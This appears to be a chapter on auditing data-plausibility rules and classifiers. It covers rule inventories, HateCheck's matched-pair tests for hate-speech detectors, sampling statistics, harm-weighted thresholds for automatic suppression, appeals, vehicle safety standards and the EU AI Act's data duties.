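An organization that wants to know whom its plausibility rules misjudge must first find the rules. A minimum confidence score, a drop-down menu, a line in a data-cleaning script or an instruction to annotators is easier to miss than a list of banned words. Counting the records before and after each step of the software helps to find such rules. If 100,000 records enter a step and 99,580 leave it, something in that step removed 420.

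### The inventory

Auditors can then write an entry for each rule. For a bank's blink check, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Reject the application unless the app detects a blink |
| Source | The app's developers; no regulator required a blink |
| Intended population | Everyone who opens an account from home |
| Known exceptions | People with eye burns, facial paralysis or recent eye surgery |
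| Action when it fires | Automatic refusal |
| Owner | The manager who can change or delete the rule |

Recording where a rule came from can reveal a problem before any testing. C4's word list, for example, came from a search box, which was a reason to ask whether it suited a different job. An empty entry under "known exceptions" usually means nobody has looked for any.

The owner also needs a date for rechecking the entry, because a rule can become false without anyone changing it, as the census edit did when states legalized same-sex marriage. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* proposes a similar practice for safety engineering, in which an organization identifies the assumptions its safety depends on and watches for signs that they no longer hold.

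### A test suite that includes permitted cases

The next step is to collect legitimate cases that might break the rules, with help from the people affected, and to run every rule on those cases. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an early model from content moderation, is a set of short English texts for testing software that detects hate speech. Almost a third of the texts resemble hateful ones but are permitted.

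The team began by interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. Most had no technical training but had been targets of online hate. One question was "What sort of content have you seen moderation systems get wrong?" Several interviewees worried about people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

The team used the interviews and earlier research to list 59 abilities that a detector should have, and wrote tests for 29 of them. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover permitted text. Each permitted text differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". The team created most of the texts by inserting slurs or the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people, into 460 templates. This lets a tester compare how a detector treats different groups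 in otherwise identical sentences.

Five annotators judged each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the text and any others from the same template. This left 3,728 texts, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 permitted.

The team tested two commercial products and two versions of Google's language model BERT, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The table shows the percentage of texts that each system classified correctly.

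| Detector | All hateful texts | All permitted texts | Reclaimed slurs | Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Quoting hate to condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 75.5 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 12.8 | 26.6 |
| BERT, second collection | 65.5 | 48.5 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 32.9 |
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 18.5 | 96.2 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja did best on permitted text because it let almost everything through, including 91% of the hateful texts. If a test suite contained only legitimate cases, having no rule would score highest, so an audit also needs to include cases that are real errors.

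Ordinary testing had missed large differences between groups. The two BERT versions scored 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100 on held-out tweets from their own collections, but on HateCheck's template sentences about disabled people, the first was right 71% of the time and the second 37%. Averages within a single test can mislead too. The first version scored 39.5% on reclaimed slurs overall, but it got every case right for one slur and every case wrong for three others.

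Röttger and colleagues wrote the texts to expose weaknesses and did not sample them from a platform, so these percentages do not measure how often real posts are falsely flagged. They also warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one weakness. They left out humour and other material that people disagree about, because every text needed a clear label. Auditors of a plausibility rule should keep disputed cases in a separate file, because those cases may show that the policy itself is unclear.

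### Later suites

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to ten languages, with 36,582 test cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The new suite drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A detector can therefore pass the whole suite without being tested on how it treats people who reclaim a slur in their own language.

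*SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds tests in languages of Southeast Asia, including Tamil. *FBHM* (2026) applies functional testing to hateful memes, which combine text with pictures, a format the original suite excluded.

The original tests remain useful for newer models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran them on three language models that had received no special training for the task. On texts that quote hate to condemn it, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. On negated hate, Llama-3 was wrong only 37% of the time, compared with 87% for the better of the two BERT versions. All three language models are old by late 2026, and current ones may do better, but the results show that progress on one kind of permitted text need not carry over to another.

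### Matched pairs for plausibility rules

An auditor can build the same kind of pairs for other rules:

| Rule | Legitimate case | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
| An object must not flicker | A pedestrian walks behind a pillar | The detector loses a pedestrian in full view |
| A child's weight must be below a limit | A child is very heavy at four visits running | A typist adds a zero at one visit |
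| A cervical procedure needs a female patient | A man who has a cervix is screened | A clerk files a woman's result in a man's chart |
| A live customer blinks | A customer cannot blink | An impostor holds up a photograph |

The pairs also show when adjusting a rule cannot help. In the third row, the sex check receives the same entries in both cases, "male" and a cervical procedure, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The rule needs more information, such as an organ inventory. In the second row, the child's earlier weights already provide the extra information needed.

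### What to sample

A test suite shows which kinds of case a rule gets wrong. To learn how often this happens, auditors have to draw random samples, and each sample answers a different question:

- A sample of the rule's firings gives its precision.
- A sample of legitimate cases from each group gives that group's false-flag rate.
- A sample of cases that the rule passed can reveal errors it missed.

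Missed errors may be too rare to find by sampling unflagged records. In the worked example with 100,000 records, the rule missed 20 errors among 99,580 unflagged records, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Auditors can instead plant known errors in a copy of the file and count how many the rule catches, as growthcleanr's developers did with simulated mistakes in children's weights.

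An audit is impossible if the system destroys the cases it rejects. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's deletions only because they could rebuild the corpus without the word list. A company that can't store everything could keep a random 1% of rejected cases for a fixed period, along with the rule each one triggered and the action taken. The sample should be random because the cases staff happen to remember will be the odd or embarrassing ones.

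### How many cases are enough

If a rule fires on none of n legitimate cases chosen at random from a group, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the group's false-flag rate. This limit comes from the same equation as the one for Kang and colleagues' 50 firings, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is now the group's false-flag rate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, p is about 3/n when n is reasonably large.

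| Legitimate cases with no false flag | Upper limit for the group's false-flag rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

To rule out a false-flag rate of 1%, auditors need about 300 cases with no false flags. With one false flag, they need about 475 cases, and with two, about 630.

Finding a serious fault takes far fewer participants than showing that false flags are rare. If a rule flags 80% of a group's legitimate cases, as in the worked example, the chance that ten randomly chosen members all pass is about one in ten million. Even at a rate of 20%, testing 14 people gives a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one false flag. A bank could have discovered in an afternoon that its app refused people who cannot blink, but it would need hundreds of participants to show that a new version almost never refuses them.

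The formula assumes that the cases are random and independent. An auditor learns less from hundreds of sentences built from a few templates than from the same number written by different people. Random sampling from the whole file is also inefficient for rare groups, since auditors would have to draw about 100,000 records to find 300 members of a group that makes up 0.3% of them. They will usually have to recruit through clinics or disability organizations instead, and those volunteers may differ from the rest of the group. A bank's own customer list is an especially poor source because it leaves out anyone the check rejected.

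When auditors test many groups, a group may also show no false flags by chance. If a rule's false-flag rate is 1% in each of 20 groups and auditors test 300 people from each, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will show no false flags. The auditors shouldn't report that group as a success without testing more people from it.

### When to suppress automatically

What a system should do with a flagged case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on how often it happens. Let T be the number of true flags, F the number of false flags, m the harm of missing an error and s the harm of suppressing a genuine case. Automatic suppression does more good than harm only if

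T × m > F × s

In the worked example, the rule flags 180 errors and 240 genuine cases, so the condition becomes 180m > 240s, or s < 0.75m. Suppressing a genuine case must therefore do less than three quarters as much harm as missing an error.

This test can be used without knowing exactly how much harm either mistake does. For the old limits on children's weights, the study by Lo and others found 14 errors and 223 false flags. Deleting the flagged values automatically would be justified only if losing a correct weight did less than about one sixteenth as much harm as keeping a wrong one, which is hard to believe in a study of severe obesity.

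The condition for automatic correction is stricter because the system must also guess the right value. If it repairs half of the 180 errors, the limit falls from 0.75 to 0.375, before counting any new mistakes it adds to records that were already wrong.

The test becomes very demanding when suppression could kill someone. Suppose ignoring a real pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking for one who isn't there. A rule that deletes doubtful pedestrians would then have to be right more than 10,000 times for every real pedestrian it deleted. By the rule of three, engineers would have to check about 30,000 random firings and find no real person among them before they could claim that precision.

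### Review, soft rules and deletion

Human review takes time but can separate errors from genuine cases. The next table compares three policies for the same 420 firings, using invented harm scores. Each review adds 5 points to the harm score, and reviewers make the wrong decision in 10% of cases, so they miss 18 errors and suppress 24 genuine records.

| Harm of missing an error | Harm of suppressing a genuine case | Total with no rule | Total with automatic suppression | Total with review |
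|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 18,000 | 240 | 3,924 |
| 100 | 200 | 18,000 | 48,000 | 8,700 |
| 5 | 20 | 900 | 4,800 | 2,670 |

The first row resembles the situation of a developer who has plenty of spare text and wants to keep malicious pages out of a training set, and automatic deletion is the best policy. The second is closer to decisions about bank accounts or medical claims, where review is best. In the third, errors do so little harm that the organization should drop the rule. The table leaves out the harm of making 240 people wait for a decision, which may be considerable if they need the money or treatment soon.

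A soft rule is useful when there is no time for review, as in a moving car, or when other evidence is available. Suppose the system acts only if a second check also flags the case, and the second check flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the genuine cases that the first one flagged. The system then correctly flags 162 errors and wrongly flags 24 genuine cases. Suppression would be worthwhile as long as suppressing a genuine case did less than 6.75 times the harm of missing an error, compared with 0.75 times before. The system would also miss 18 more errors. This works only if the second check does not share the first one's assumption. A waist measurement can confirm that a child is heavy, but a second weight limit from the same growth chart adds almost no evidence.

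Adding up harm has a serious weakness: a large benefit to many people can outweigh repeated harm to a few. In the version of the worked example with 1,800 true flags, suppression would pass the test even if it did seven times as much harm as a missed error, and the same people might be rejected every time they applied. Auditors should therefore also limit each group's false-flag rate, or require another route that its members can use in practice.

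### Overrides and appeals

Once a rule is running, auditors can get continuing evidence from overrides and appeals. When a reviewer looks at a case and reverses the decision, the flag was usually false, and the reviewer's reason may reveal an exception to add to the inventory. Auditors should still check a sample of reversals, because busy staff may approve every request and some requests will be fraudulent.

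Counting successful appeals badly understates the number of false flags. Suppose that 30% of the 240 wrongly flagged people in the worked example appeal, and reviewers reverse 80% of those decisions. The organization records about 58 false flags. If it assumes the other 362 flags were correct, it will calculate a precision of 86%, when the real figure is 43%.

The undercount is probably worst for the people a rule affects most. A blind customer may be unable to use the appeal form, and someone the same check has refused five times may not try again. The adaptive-clothing sellers who gave up on Facebook filed no more appeals, and the people whose pages were filtered out of C4 or whose videos TikTok restricted never had a decision to appeal.

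Auditors can correct for some of this by contacting a random sample of people who did not appeal. They can also count unfinished applications, repeated attempts and claims that a clinic never resubmitted. They can ask organizations that support affected people, which hear from many who never complain to the company. The interviews for HateCheck drew on this kind of experience, since most of the organizations involved monitored and reported online hate.

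### Standards for vehicles

Vehicle safety standards already include some of this work. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software, on the assumption that a system is safe if it does what its designers intended. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian without any such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, fills this gap by covering hazards that arise when a system cannot perceive its surroundings properly or its specification is inadequate.

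The second cause closely describes a bad plausibility rule. Uber's one-second braking delay worked as its engineers had specified, and the specification itself was the hazard. ISO also includes foreseeable misuse by other road users, which could cover someone who crosses the road outside a crosswalk. The standard has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and it includes monitoring after the vehicle is in use. ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

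UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Companies that follow it write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard includes long lists of topics to consider but describes them as incomplete, and designers are expected to add their own. This is a practical response to McCarthy's point that nobody can list every exception.

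Companies must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that link the safety case to what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that a safety case can fail when a design assumption proves false in use, for example because the environment has changed. A company whose rule discards brief detections could count how often a discarded object turned out to be a person.

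Neither standard sets numerical thresholds for an audit. UL says that its standard does not define an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for safety, so a company still has to decide how many false flags are too many and defend that decision.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as part of a medical device. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their data sets for bias and gaps, and their data management must cover cleaning, labelling and assumptions about what the data represent. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. Developers of a high-risk medical system would therefore need to examine a filter that removes severely obese children from its training data. The Act does not set a maximum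 false-flag rate.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU had planned to have the whole Act in force by August 2027, but Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were still waiting for technical standards to help them comply. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Motor vehicles are largely exempt because separate EU laws govern them.

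It is less certain that a hand-written rule counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows fixed human instructions, such as a database filter, but include expert systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. A weight limit in a spreadsheet probably falls outside the Act, while a program that reasons from hundreds of traffic rules may fall inside it. If a high-risk system involves no training, the data duties apply only to its test data.

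Lawyers have criticized this boundary. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the examples and said they magnified a contradiction in the Act about human-written rules. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. Until then, a company could escape the data duties by using a crude rule instead of a learned model, even if the rule misjudged more people.

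### Exploited exceptions

Dishonest people can learn what to claim from a published exception, and auditors can include the resulting errors in the calculation. Suppose an exception would spare 200 of the 240 genuine cases in the worked example but let through 20 more errors. If s is the harm of suppressing a genuine case and m is the harm of missing an error, the exception is worthwhile when 200s > 20m, which means s must be more than a tenth of m. If the two harms are equal, the exception is worthwhile as long as fewer than 200 extra errors get through.

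The number may rise as people learn about the exception, so the organization has to keep measuring it. It should also add known tricks to the test suite, so that an engineer who loosens a rule can see at once whether the rule has become easier to evade. HateCheck, for example, has five tests for altered spellings, such as digits in place of letters, alongside its tests for permitted text.

### Groups too small to measure

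Some groups will never provide 300 testers. As the calculations above show, a dozen people can still reveal a serious fault, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that an exception exists. Auditors can also pool people whom a rule affects in the same way. For example, eye burns, facial paralysis and recent surgery can all prevent a blink.

If 50 people from each of six groups all pass, the 300 passes together suggest an average false-flag rate below about 1%, but the rate for any single group could still be as high as about 6%. Auditors should report both figures. No sample will help someone whose condition is almost unique, so the safeguard has to be a person with the authority to override the rule.

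### Data that can harm the people it describes

To calculate a false-flag rate for disabled or transgender people, auditors need to know who belongs to each group. A list of members can expose them to discrimination if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. Even a table of results can identify a person when a group has only two or three members.

Instead of adding a field to the main database, auditors can often invite volunteers to test the system and keep the results separate from customer accounts. They can ask volunteers whether they can blink, without asking for a diagnosis. Invented records are enough to test many written rules, since a sex check processes a made-up patient's record exactly as it would a real one. Invented faces are less reliable for testing a camera.

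Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers use health, ethnicity and other sensitive data to find and correct bias if they can show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also protect the data, restrict access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. The article, added in 2026, extends this permission beyond high-risk systems but does not require developers of other systems to look for bias. Before it was adopted, the EU's data protection bodies asked in a joint opinion that such processing still be limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports.

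One condition forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data. This protects the people concerned, but it may prevent an independent auditor from checking a company's figures. The auditor could still bring separate test cases, recruit consenting volunteers and ask the company to run its rules on them.
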